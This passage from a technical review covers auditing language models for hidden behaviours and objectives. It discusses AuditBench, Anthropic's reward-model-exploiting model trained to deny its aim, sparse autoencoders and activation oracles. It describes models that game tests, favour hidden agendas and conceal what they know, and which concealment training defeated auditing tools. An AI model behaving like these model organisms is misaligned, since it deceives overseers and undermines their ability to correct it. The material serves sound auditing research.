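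These results are encouraging for black-box methods, but the test favours them somewhat. Casademunt and colleagues preferred questions that the models sometimes answered truthfully over those they always refused, so asking repeatedly could already reveal some of the knowledge. The censorship may also be shallower than the concealment of a model that protects a goal of its own.

### Fourteen hidden behaviours

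Many things an auditor would want to find are behaviours rather than single facts. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 such behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B. One version subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, another gives Anthropic researchers nothing but praise, and another cheats on programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code.

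Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrate the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 documents that describe it. Many of the models then confessed when asked, so the researchers trained them further not to confess. One version of this training used only examples of evasive replies, while a harsher version also penalised confessions. Combining the behaviours, planting methods and versions of this further training gave 56 models.

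An investigator agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model with one extra tool at a time, then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone. Tools for prefilling replies, sampling the user's messages or continuing plain text made no difference by themselves. They became the three best tools when another model generated many varied prompts for them, with success rates of 52%, 53% and 58%.

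The agent had often failed to use the simple versions. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain-text continuation, the agent never tried it. The 58% is also partly due to how some of the models were trained. Prompted continuation succeeded in over 80% of runs on models trained on documents, probably because a model that has learned a secret from documents readily writes more of them.

Internal readings helped mainly on the easiest models, those trained on documents and then shown evasive replies. On these models, the five white-box tools had an average success rate of 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. On the models penalised for confessing, the tools lowered the success rate by almost four points. The logit lens and dictionary features helped little on any type of model. Adding an honesty direction made results worse, because the models then admitted to faults they did not have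 and the agent followed these false leads.

The agent can also miss the right clue in a reading. For the model that cheats at programming, dictionary features referred to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues expect more capable agents to miss fewer such clues.

Another likely cause is that the logit lens, the dictionary features and the activation oracles (models that answer questions about activations) all used the model's activations on 50 generic prompts. A behaviour that appears only with Anthropic researchers may not be active on any of those prompts, and no white-box tool helped to find it. When the model was prompted to write user messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. This let the agent find the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one of the two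 versions shown evasive replies, and in 14 of 16 on the other.

The hardest models to audit were those that learned from demonstrations and were then penalised for confessing. No tool, black-box or white-box, raised the success rate on them by more than 2.1 points over ordinary chat. Even these models may be easier to audit than one whose hidden behaviour emerged gradually in normal training, because fine-tuning for one behaviour changes a small part of the network that is fairly easy to interpret.

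## Sparse dictionaries and the search for a hidden objective

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) breaks activations down into entries from a learned dictionary. Researchers do not have to decide in advance what to look for, which makes SAEs attractive for auditing a model when they don't know what it is hiding. In Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), a single researcher used an SAE to find the key evidence of a model's hidden objective within 90 minutes. Later experiments raised the question of whether that evidence came from the model's activations or from the text used to train the dictionary.

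### How an SAE rewrites an activation

An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns an activation h into a much longer list f, with one number for each dictionary entry, and the decoder rebuilds the activation from that list:

f = ReLU(W_enc·h + b_enc), ĥ = W_dec·f + b_dec.

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one dictionary entry, so the rebuilt activation ĥ is a weighted sum of these directions plus a constant. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) used dictionaries with about 16,000 to one million entries for activations of a few thousand numbers.

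With that many entries, an SAE could rebuild almost anything by using a little of each. To prevent this, training adds a penalty on the total weight:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …).

The first term is the reconstruction error, and λ sets the weight of the sparsity penalty. In the invented example below, the activation is (3, 1.3, 1.5), the dictionary has four entries, the constant is zero and λ is 0.1.

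| Entry | Direction | Weight, two entries | Weight, three entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipes | (1, 0, 0) | 3 | 3 |
| Chocolate | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 2 | 0 |
| French text | (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 1.3 |
| Computer code | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 1.5 |
| Rebuilt activation | | (3, 1.2, 1.6) | (3, 1.3, 1.5) |
| Reconstruction error | | 0.02 | 0 |
| Sparsity penalty | | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Loss | | 0.52 | 0.58 |

The three-entry version is exact, but the two-entry version has the lower loss, so training favours it. Some newer designs keep only a fixed number of the largest weights, and others set weights below a learned threshold to zero.

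The method assumes that an activation is a sum of a few fixed directions, each with its own meaning. The loss does not test this, because it rewards any dictionary that rebuilds activations from a few entries. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), three of four leading designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the known features in artificial data, although they explained about 71% of the variance. Real activations may be easier or harder to split up than this data, but good reconstruction is weak evidence that the entries match the model's own concepts.

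### Where the labels come from

Training produces numbered entries without names. Researchers label an entry by running a large collection of text through the model, gathering the passages where the entry is most active, and asking a language model what they have in common, so the label is a guess based on those examples.

Kantamneni and colleagues found several labels that would mislead an auditor. One entry picked out examples related to Italy with an AUROC of 0.989, but its label was "names of researchers and scientific authors", so anyone searching the labels for Italy would have missed it.

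Another entry, labeled "mentions of living rooms", detected the phrase "living room" in English text with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.64 on French translations of the same text. Kantamneni and colleagues then had the phrase translated into 15 languages. The entry was most active on the English version and not active on the French at all, so it responds mostly to English wording, although its label describes a concept.

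### A model that plays to its grader

Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, which scores replies by imitating human judgement. Anthropic's researchers invented 52 flaws that such reward models might have. For example, a reward model might give high scores to any recipe containing chocolate, even one for an omelette. It might also give higher scores to Python code with a certain style of variable names, or lower scores to replies that tell users to see a doctor.

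The researchers first trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents, including blog posts, academic papers and webinar transcripts, that presented these flaws as established facts. This alone did not make the model exploit them. A second stage of training rewarded it for exploiting 47 of the 52, and it then exploited the remaining five too. Chocolate in recipes and variable names are unrelated except that, according to the documents, both earn high scores. The best explanation for why the model exploited the five untrained flaws is therefore that it aims for whatever it believes reward models score highly.

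At this point the model readily admitted its aim. The researchers then trained it never to admit this, partly by teaching it that reward models penalise such admissions. The finished model acts on its knowledge but denies having it, so it meets even the stricter definition of latent knowledge.

### The blind game

The researchers who trained the model gave it to four other teams, who knew nothing about its training. After an open-ended investigation, each team received one example of the odd behaviour and had to explain its cause and list other behaviours with the same cause.

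According to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a review of new papers, three of the four teams had a representative sample of the training data, and two of those three could also use SAEs. All three succeeded. The fourth team, which had neither, failed.

The teams began by chatting with the model and noting its quirks. For example, it put chocolate in a sushi recipe and wrote that this added depth of flavour. When asked to rate its own sycophancy, it answered 8.5 out of 10. Some auditors started a "hidden scratchpad" for the model to continue, and it sometimes wrote that it had to avoid mentioning reward models.

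The decisive step was to find the invented documents, which made up a very small part of the data. After that, a team could read the list of flaws or ask the model to describe them in full. The fastest team found the documents with an SAE. One researcher gave the model sentences such as "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the entries that became active. One entry was most active on training passages about flaws in reward models.

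The team with the training data but no SAEs also won, so the result is stronger evidence for the value of training data access than for the value of SAEs. Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from the teams' relative performance because there were only four.

The model may also have been unusually easy to audit. In the comments on Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, one of the researchers points out that the documents stated the flaws outright, which probably made the knowledge easier for the model to put into words. Given an empty prompt, the model revealed information about the flaws in 2.4% of the texts it wrote. The researcher expects the rate would have been close to zero if the documents had been mixed into the original pretraining data.

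### A search index over training data

The SAE's success at first astonished Anthropic's researchers, who seemed to have extracted something the model knew but would not say. They then tried semantic search, which ranks documents by how similar they are in meaning to a query. With the sentence about "potentially concerning behaviors" as the query, it found the invented documents just as well as the SAE had. The sentence and the documents are both about AI systems behaving in unintended ways, so the search could match them without any information from the audited model.

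The SAE did better in a second test. A semantic search of the training data using the text of a chocolate omelette recipe returns other recipes. But while the model was writing such a recipe, the active SAE entries included some for reward-model flaws as well as some for cooking. Switching the reward-model entries on and off showed that they helped cause the chocolate to appear. The recipe does not mention reward models, so here the connection must have come from the model. However, the researchers already knew the objective when they ran this test, and a blind auditor might have overlooked those entries among the ones about food.

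In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* tested AI agents on the same game. An agent could chat with the model, analyse its training data and use interpretability tools. It solved the game in 13% of runs, and one weakness was that it tended to fixate on an early hypothesis. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42%. Interpretability tools and semantic search were the most important to the agents' success. Anthropic had used this game to develop the agents, so their success rates may be lower in other audits.

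Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) report in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that the agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one whose training data left out the invented documents.

One explanation is that the SAE works as a search index. Researchers interpret an entry by reading the training passages where it is most active. If those passages include the invented documents, the auditor can read about the secret there. If the SAE was trained on other text, the passages contain no such account, whatever the model is computing.

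The other explanation is that a rare concept may never get an entry. Suppose an entry for a concept would reduce the loss by 10 each time the concept appeared, but it appears in only one token in ten million. The average reduction is then one millionth per token. An entry that reduces the loss by only 0.1, but applies to one token in a thousand, has an average reduction a hundred times as large. Since the number of entries is limited, training will tend to use them for common concepts, even if the rare one is clearly present in the activations when it occurs.

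A later version of the audit fits this second explanation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained an SAE on generic text only. Its entries revealed individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but not the idea of flawed reward models behind them. The SAE did not reliably help an auditing agent in any setting. A verbalizer trained on generic text could describe the idea, so it was still readable at the layer studied.

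A developer can avoid the problem by training the dictionary on the model's own training data, although this takes more resources and assumes that the relevant text is in the sample. Outside auditors usually have no such data. And if a model acquires its objective through reinforcement learning, there may be no document that describes it.

SAE entries can also reflect how a model conceals something without revealing what it conceals. *43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession* tested a version of the hidden-objective model based on Llama 3.3 70B and found that a consistent set of entries separated evasive answers from confessions. Part of the difference came from phrasing the model already used before the training. These entries could help flag suspicious answers, but they may respond to the language of refusal rather than to the hidden objective.

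### Dictionaries against plain probes

When auditors know which concept they want and have labelled examples, they can train a probe on either the activations or the dictionary entries. The entries are computed from the activations, so they cannot contain more information, but they might still help a probe generalise. A probe trained on the activations can combine thousands of numbers and pick up accidental patterns in the examples. Limiting the probe to a few meaningful entries gives it less opportunity to do so.

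Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 sets of examples with yes/no labels, such as whether a headline made the front page or whether one sentence follows from another. For each set, they chose the 16 or 128 entries whose average activity differed most between the two classes, and trained a logistic regression on them. They compared these regressions with five kinds of probe that use activations directly.

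To avoid favouring SAEs by picking the best of many results afterwards, they simulated a researcher who tries every method, keeps the one that does best on validation data, and then measures it on test data. With plenty of balanced data, this researcher would have picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets. But including SAE probes slightly lowered the average score, because some of those picks did worse on the test data.

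They then made the task harder in ways that should favour a probe with fewer accidental patterns to learn. They cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one class as rare as 5%, or flipped up to half of the labels. On average, SAE probes did not meaningfully improve results in any of these conditions. On eight datasets where the test text differed from the training text, for instance in language, the SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression on the activations.

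Some apparent advantages of SAE probes disappeared when plain probes could use the same information. On 60 of the sets, SAE probes that used each entry's highest value anywhere in the text won 19.6% of the time against plain probes that read only the last token. When the plain probes could also read the whole text, this fell to 8.7%. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* reports that throughout the project, promising results for SAEs vanished once the researchers found a strong alternative.

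In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached a similar conclusion after training probes on Gemma 2 9B to detect users with harmful intentions. They disguised some harmful requests with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusal. They also made some requests harmless without removing the alarming text, for example by asking only how many words it contained. The final test used jailbreaks and transformations that were not in the training data.

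Plain linear probes were nearly perfect even on the new prompts. No single SAE entry could separate the training examples well. About 20 together could, but they did distinctly worse than a plain probe on the new prompts. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

The most informative result for latent knowledge came from a probe trained on the rebuilt activation ĥ. This probe could use any direction, so sparsity did not limit it, but it still did significantly worse on the new prompts than a probe trained on the original h. Some information about harmful intent must therefore have been in the part of the activation that the SAE failed to rebuild, which an auditor who reads only dictionary entries cannot see.

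Smith and colleagues did find SAEs useful for checking data. They learned from the entries that harmful and harmless examples differed in irrelevant formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. Kantamneni and colleagues noticed that one entry separated AI-written text from human text mainly by punctuation, because the AI texts more often ended in a full stop. They found the same thing with a plain probe by looking at the text where it was most active.

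After these results and similar ones elsewhere, the DeepMind team made basic research on SAEs a lower priority. It no longer expected SAEs to transform interpretability, though it did not consider them useless.

### Discovery without labels

Sam Marks, who had worked on the hidden-objective audit, objected that such comparisons are a poor test of dictionaries. Even an SAE that split activations perfectly into human concepts might not produce better probes, because a classifier that depends on a few concepts need not generalise better than one that depends on many. Marks thought a fairer test would have a person read the labels and remove entries that should be irrelevant.

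Marks expects most of the value of interpretability to come from cases where no data can separate two mechanisms. One of Marks's examples is a model that might be reporting either what it thinks is correct or what a human thinks is correct. These two possibilities are called the direct translator and the human simulator, and a plain probe cannot tell them apart using labels on which both agree. In principle, a dictionary could have a separate entry for each.

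The evidence that this works in practice is limited. In an earlier experiment, Marks and others removed a classifier's reliance on gender without having examples that separated gender from the property they wanted it to detect. Deleting gendered words later turned out to work well too. Marks accepts that the task was easier than it had seemed and that the result gives weaker support for using the technique on harder problems. Separating "true" from "people believe this" would also require much more precise labels than the one that described a dictionary entry about Italy as names of researchers.

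A member of the DeepMind team replied that a slightly worse result would have been acceptable, but such a large gap suggested that the SAE had not found the right concepts. Either harmful intent is not a single concept in the model, or the SAE failed to learn it. Another commenter proposed a third possibility, that the SAE had learned the *model's* concept of harm, which differs a little from the one in the labels. If so, the SAE's entries should predict the model's behaviour, such as when it will refuse, better than they predict human judgements. That test would be more relevant to an auditor, who wants to know what the model represents internally.

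The strongest results for dictionaries come from searches without a predefined target. *Towards data-centric interpretability* argues that a large dictionary supplies many hypotheses that nobody would have thought to test. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compared how often entries were active on different models' answers and found that Grok-4 clarified ambiguous requests more often than nine other leading models. The method found larger differences than a language model did when reading the same answers, at between one-eighth and one-half of the cost.

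Dictionaries and language models also detect different things. *Data-centric interpretability* (2026) examined training runs in which language models learned to play the strategy game Diplomacy. SAE entries revealed role-playing, garbled output and switches between languages, while a language model that summarised the games found strategic behaviour and bugs in the game's software. These studies support using SAEs to sort large amounts of text. They are not evidence that an SAE can extract a secret, because the behaviour was already visible in the text to anyone who knew where to look.

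### An extraction method that starts from the answer

Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *MechELK*, use a dictionary to make models give correct answers that they would otherwise withhold or get wrong. For a question with the correct answer y*, the method has three stages:

1. *Locate.* Complete the question with the correct answer and with each wrong one, and pick the 20 entries whose activity differs most. Use the layer where copying in the activation from the correct completion raises the probability of y* most.
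2. *Verify.* Move the activation h a small distance ε in both directions along each entry's direction v, and compute

   score = [P(y* | h + εv) − P(y* | h − εv)] / 2ε.

The method keeps the entries that score above 0.15. To elicit the hidden objective, it adds a weighted sum of these entries to the activation, and the model then generates its answer.

If ε is 0.1 and the two probabilities are 0.32 and 0.28, the score is 0.04 / 0.2 = 0.2, so the entry stays.

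Park and colleagues report an average accuracy of 84.7% across three benchmarks, compared with 78.5% for contrast-consistent search. The six results they list for each method average 83.4% and 74.0%, so the reported averages are unreliable.

A more basic problem is that every stage before the final answer uses y*. Directions chosen because they raise the probability of an answer will tend to produce that answer, whether or not the model knew it. One could test for this by replacing y* with a wrong answer and measuring how often the model then gives that answer. If it did so nearly as often as it gave the correct one, the reported accuracy would measure how easily the model can be steered. Because the method requires y*, an auditor who does not know the correct answer could not run it.

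Park and colleagues attribute 42% of the failures they analysed to knowledge spread over several layers, which a method that reads one layer will miss. They attribute another 31% to the SAE failing to reconstruct the relevant features, typically for facts that were rare or combined many elements.

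## Activation oracles: training a language model to answer questions about activations

An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them in ordinary words. An auditor can ask it "What is the secret word?" without collecting the labelled examples that a probe needs or reading through the long list of entries that a sparse dictionary produces. Oracles build on the finding that a language model can describe some of its own activations if a researcher inserts them into a suitable prompt.

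### Patching an activation into another prompt

*Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) gave this technique a general form that requires no training. The method runs a model on one text, such as "Diana, Princess of Wales", and saves the activation of the last token at some layer. It then runs the model on a second prompt that lists a few names with short descriptions and ends in a placeholder, replacing the placeholder's activation with the saved one. The model continues the prompt by describing whatever the saved activation represents.

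Activations from the first two layers of the model Vicuna 13B produced the description "Country in the United Kingdom". At layer 4 the description was of a title for queens, and at layer 6 it was of Diana, Princess of Wales, with the years of her birth and death. The model seems to assemble the name over several layers, starting from "Wales".

Patching was significantly more accurate than a linear probe on six of 12 kinds of fact and less accurate on one. Its accuracy at identifying a company's chief executive was 48%, compared with 5% for the probe. The comparison favours patching because half of the tasks had fewer than 40 examples to train a probe on, and patching was scored as correct if inserting the activation at any layer produced the right answer.

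Ghandeharioun and colleagues also point out that the layers after the insertion can add information. The saved activation may contain only "Diana", and the rest of the network may supply the dates. A correct answer therefore shows that the model can produce the fact from the activation, but not that the activation contained it.

### Training the reader

Patching is also unreliable. Activations from the middle of a network are unlike the input its early layers normally receive, and Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2026) attribute the brittleness of Patchscopes and SelfIE, a similar method, to this mismatch. In *LatentQA*, first released in 2024, they trained a copy of the model to handle such input.

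Pan and colleagues built each training prompt from an instruction, such as "Imagine you are a pirate", and an ordinary request, such as "What color is the sky?" Another model wrote questions and answers about how the instruction would affect the reply, for example "How will the assistant speak?" and "Like a pirate". The decoder, a copy of the model being studied, was trained to produce the answer from the question and the activations. Pan and colleagues often withheld the activations of the instruction itself, because the decoder could have answered just by reading the word "pirate" from them. The activations of the request still contain some information about the instruction, which reaches them through attention. The dataset has 16,732 examples.

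In one test, a model secretly played one of 25 scientists. The decoder saw only the activations from the user's messages, yet it identified the scientist with accuracy 18.7 percentage points higher than GPT-4, which read the full conversation. With a more varied list of characters, the decoder's accuracy was 2.7 points higher than GPT-4's. SelfIE's accuracy was more than 75 points lower than the decoder's on both lists.

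### How an oracle receives an activation

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, asked whether such a decoder could become a general tool that answers questions unlike any in its training. An oracle's prompt gives the number of the layer that the activations come from, one placeholder for each activation, and a question:

Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?

The oracle processes this prompt normally through its second layer. At each placeholder it then has an activation h of its own, and the researchers add the activation v from the model under study:

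h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖,

where ‖h‖ is the length of h. Dividing v by its length keeps only its direction, and multiplying by ‖h‖ gives it the same length as h. For instance, if h is (3, 4), with length 5, and v is (0, 20), the oracle continues with (3, 4) + 5 · (0, 1) = (3, 9). The scaling lets one oracle read activations of very different sizes, including differences between two activations, but it discards any information in the length of v. Karvonen and colleagues had first tried replacing h outright, as Pan and colleagues did. At this layer, that made the activations at the placeholders grow about 100,000-fold during training.

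They trained each oracle on three kinds of data:

| Task | Examples | What the oracle has to produce |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about system prompts, from LatentQA | 64,000 | "What is the assistant's tone?" – "Formal and professional" |
| Seven sets of yes/no questions | 336,000 | "Is this statement true?" – "No" |
| Neighbouring text | 600,000 | The words just before or after the activations |

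The last task needs no labels, because the answers come from the text itself. Training on all one million examples took 10 hours on one H100 graphics processor for the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B, and 90 processor-hours on the newer H200 for a 70-billion-parameter Llama. The oracle is the original model plus a small set of trained weights. All of its training activations came from the original model, so it had received none from a fine-tuned version before the tests.

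### Four tests with hidden answers

For three of the four main tests, Karvonen and colleagues used the secret-keeping models from Cywiński and colleagues. Each model received a demand for its secret and declined, and the oracle then answered one question about the activations. The table compares its accuracy with the best earlier results on the same prompts:

| Secret | Oracle | Best earlier white-box method | Best black-box method |
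|---|---|---|---|
| Taboo word | 21% | 4% | 7% |
| Encoded instruction | 59% | 52% | 97% |
| User's gender | 97% | 87% | 98% |

The oracle beat every earlier white-box method and took much less work per task. For the instruction, however, an auditor would get far better results by having the model write the user's next message.

The fourth test used six models fine-tuned to give bad medical, risky financial or dangerous sports advice. The oracle received the difference between the fine-tuned and original models' activations on an unrelated request for a joke, and an agent used the oracle's descriptions to guess what the training had been about. The agent scored about 2 out of 5, as it did with the activation-difference tools of Minder and colleagues. A score of 2 means the agent identified the subject, such as finance, but did not identify the advice as harmful.

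More varied training helped. In ten of the 12 combinations of model and test, the oracle did best when trained on all three kinds of data, and in the other two it came within the margin of error of the best result. To separate the effect of variety from that of quantity, Karvonen and colleagues held the total at 400,000 examples and gave 60% of them to the neighbouring-text task. The oracle improved on most tests, although it had fewer questions and answers to learn from. Training on the full million examples improved it further.

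The choice of which tokens' activations to give the oracle can matter as much as its training. An oracle trained only on the LatentQA questions named the taboo word 4.4% of the time when given activations from the whole prompt, and 21.6% of the time when given only those from the single token that opens the reply.

### Is the answer in the activation or in the text?

Many earlier tests of verbalizers did not require activations. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues showed this for Patchscopes and LatentQA in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2026), first released in 2025, before activation oracles existed. Privileged information here means what someone could learn from a model's internals but not from its input text.

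Li and colleagues began with six kinds of fact that earlier papers had used, such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. They compared the two verbalizers with an ordinary copy of the same model that read the input text and the question. These are the average accuracies:

| Model | LatentQA decoder | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.68 |

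If the decoder had used anything beyond the text and its general knowledge, it should have done better than the copy without activations. On these questions there was nothing more to use, because any copy of the model knows that Americans pay in dollars.

A decoder doesn't see the input text, so Li and colleagues checked whether that text can be recovered from the activations. They trained a separate model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct the input from the activations at layer 15, then gave an ordinary Llama the reconstruction and the question. Llama scored 0.82 on currencies and 0.76 on sports, while the decoder scored 0.79 and 0.84. A verbalizer could therefore succeed by *text inversion*, working out what the model had read and answering from that. The experiment shows that text inversion would be enough for most of these questions, but it doesn't establish that the decoder works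 this way.

### When the two models know different things

To tell where an answer came from, Li and colleagues trained the model under study on facts the verbalizer had never seen. They invented people with six attributes each, such as country of origin and favourite food, and wrote biographies and interviews about them. In the first of three versions, the names and attributes went together plausibly. In the second, they shuffled the attributes among the people, and in the third, they made up both the names and the attributes.

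The LatentQA decoder's average accuracy over the six attributes was about 33% on the plausible version, 4% on the shuffled one and 0% on the made-up one. A model that saw only the text scored about 15% on the plausible version, so stereotypes about names explain some of the decoder's success there. On the shuffled version, the decoder's answers matched the unshuffled attributes better than those the model had learned.

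Training the verbalizer on the made-up facts as well brought its accuracy to about 24%. Li and colleagues then had a verbalizer trained on the made-up facts read the activations of a model that hadn't been trained on them. A faithful verbalizer should have got nothing right, but this one was right about 27% of the time. Each attribute had at most ten possible values, so lucky guesses probably account for a good part of both figures, but even a lucky guess attributed knowledge to the model that it didn't have.

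The verbalizers also failed to read activations from a different family of models. Li and colleagues trained a Ministral decoder on Llama's activations, and it scored 0.00 on currencies, compared with 0.79 for a Llama decoder. Its best score on any of the six kinds of fact was 0.20. Patchscopes scored at most 0.14 between the two families, even with a trained linear map to convert the activations, but in this test it had also done poorly within Llama.

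Ghandeharioun and colleagues had succeeded with two models from the same family. They patched activations from Vicuna 7B into Vicuna 13B, and the larger model described most names better than the smaller one could. Karvonen and colleagues also cite earlier work in which verbalizers read other models' activations, so an oracle may not always have to be trained from the model it reads. For now, an auditor will probably have to train an oracle from a copy of each new model, which requires the model's weights and some computing time.

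One possible explanation for the family barrier, raised in a comment on the post *Activation Oracles*, is that oracles work by introspection. Inserting an activation may push the oracle into the other model's train of thought, which it then reports as its own. This would require the two models to represent things in much the same way. It would also explain why an oracle so easily mixes in its own knowledge.

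### How much of the critique survives

The taboo word is a good test of the stronger claim that verbalizers convey no privileged information. The prompt was "This is a demand, not a request. What is the word?", which gives no hint of "moon" or "gold". The oracle comes from the original model, which never learned the word. Neither text inversion nor the oracle's own knowledge can explain its 21% accuracy.

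In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) extended this result to four oracles with 8 to 27 billion parameters. They asked models for hints about the word instead of the word itself, but read the activations before the models had written any hints. The oracles were right 17% to 65% of the time.

The encoded instruction is weaker evidence because it appears in the prompt in Base64, and an oracle could in principle recover the encoded text and decode it itself.

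Karvonen and colleagues also built their own version of the shuffled people. Given activations from "My name is" and a name, an untrained model got about 5% of the attributes right and the full oracle about 14%, averaged over the open models. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. These results suggest that narrow training caused part of the failure Li and colleagues found. Still, 14% is low, and the fine-tuned models' own knowledge was fragile. They answered over 80% of open questions about these people correctly but only about 55% of yes/no questions, where guessing would give 50%.

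Two parts of the critique stand. First, a test cannot show whether an oracle reads activations if the answer is in the text or in the oracle's general knowledge. Second, even if an oracle can read activations, we cannot tell from a particular answer whether it did. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, encountered this problem with censored Chinese models. Their oracle for Qwen3 described what the model was concealing about Falun Gong and Tiananmen, but it sometimes revealed more when they inserted no activations. It had learned about these subjects in its own pretraining, and the oracle training had apparently loosened its censorship.

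### The same words with a different state behind them

Jakkli and colleagues also designed tests in which nearby text couldn't help the oracle. In one, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters worked on problems that were either complete or missing a necessary number, such as the dimensions of a swimming pool. The researchers picked 54 fragments of its reasoning that could occur in either case, such as "That means we only need to", and compared the oracle's answers on activations from each fragment in a complete problem and in an incomplete one. The oracle gave the same answer for both in 53 of the 54 cases, and never correctly identified a problem as incomplete.

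In another test, the oracle had to predict the answer to an arithmetic problem before the model wrote it. The oracle kept giving the same few numbers, including 10 and 12, for problems with answers such as −8,369. The failure is hard to interpret because the model may not have worked out the answer by then.

The oracle did better at explaining why a model was about to backtrack partway through a calculation. About 10% of its answers were correct and specific, and about 5% remained after the researchers removed cases that another model could solve from the preceding text. They then edited the earlier reasoning so that the model backtracked for a different reason, but kept the words the same at the point where the oracle read the activations. Whenever the oracle's answer changed to match the new reason, the new answer repeated a keyword from just before that point.

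Jakkli and colleagues found some successes. When they weakly steered the model towards talking like a pirate, the oracle detected the change before another model could detect it in the text. Choosing among four possible reasons for a change of mind, the oracle was right 66% of the time, compared with 47% for a model given only the text, but there were just 15 questions. The conference version, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, recommends that every evaluation include a run without activations and tasks that text inversion cannot solve.

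### Wording, confidence and invention

An oracle's accuracy also depends on how the auditor phrases the question. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reported that simple rewordings raised or lowered the scores of their oracles for Claude Opus 4.6 by about 10%. For example, they asked about a suspicious answer in two ways, once with "Why did the assistant answer with this?" and once by asking whether ethical concern had led to it. To reduce the effect of option order, *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asks whether a model believes it is "in evaluation or in deployment", then swaps the two options and averages the results.

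Some of the apparent failures come from a bias in how oracles answer yes-or-no questions. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, found that Qwen oracles tend to answer "No" to everything. On a sycophancy test, the original oracle's written answers were right 50% of the time, but the probabilities it assigned to "Yes" and "No" gave an AUROC of 0.83. This bias can't be the whole explanation for the earlier negative results, since Jakkli and colleagues had measured an AUROC of only 0.60 on their own 20-prompt sycophancy test.

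Confident inventions are a more serious problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked an oracle about a response concerning ways to bypass electronic locks. It answered with an unrelated theory about memorable brand names, including that someone had chosen the name "C4YOURSELF" to be "sticky". They think a question makes such inventions harder to spot because it supplies a topic for a plausible answer. Their oracles had learned to answer questions from the LatentQA data alone, which probably made the problem worse. Oracles can also be too vague. In one of Jakkli and colleagues' tests, a judge model rated 49% of the answers as too generic to be useful.

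The oracle's stated confidence doesn't help distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. In one of Torrielli and colleagues' examples, the secret was "blue", and the oracle gave 100% confidence for both a correct answer and a wrong one. Sampling 20 times was more informative, since 75% of the samples agreed with the correct answer and only 10% with the wrong one. Bauer and colleagues also used agreement between samples on the taboo words. Keeping only answers on which at least eight of ten samples agreed raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3%, but left fewer than one answer in five.

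Scoring each of the 20 candidate words directly worked best in the confidence study, and more than doubled accuracy on one oracle. When the oracles answered in free text, generic words such as "secret" took probability away from the right answer. But few auditors will have a list of 20 words that is sure to contain the secret. They would also need to choose the right layer. The largest Qwen oracle was 6% accurate with activations from halfway through the model and 41% accurate with activations from three quarters of the way through. Karvonen and colleagues, however, had found that halfway worked better on their secret-keeping tests.

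### From answerable questions to unanswerable ones

Training an oracle requires questions with known answers, which come from an instruction in the prompt, a label in a dataset or the next few words of a text. An auditor asks questions whose answers nobody knows, so the method assumes that the skill learned in training extends to them. Training doesn't enforce this. An oracle could get a nearly perfect training score by reconstructing the text from the activations and saying what a well-informed reader would conclude, much like the human simulator in the vault example. A November 2026 survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still lists generalisation among LatentQA's open problems.

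The taboo results show that the skill extends from instructions in a prompt to a word stored in the weights, but in both cases the oracle has to name a familiar concept that is influencing the model. The skill did not carry over to the missing-number test, where the questions were about the state of the model's reasoning and less like those used in training.

Bauer and colleagues suspect that many LatentQA questions ask for details that the activations don't contain, so training on them rewards guessing. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a model's reasoning in two and write questions about the second half that would be hard to answer from the text of the first half but might be answerable from its activations. Replacing the LatentQA questions with these raised the oracle's score on their benchmark from 0.24 to 0.31, where 0 is chance. Reading five neighbouring layers at once, training on the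 model's own writing and inserting the activations more strongly raised it to 0.44. Even so, they describe the gains in capability as marginal, and their oracle still frequently makes things up. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) instead feeds activations from every layer into the matching layers of the oracle.

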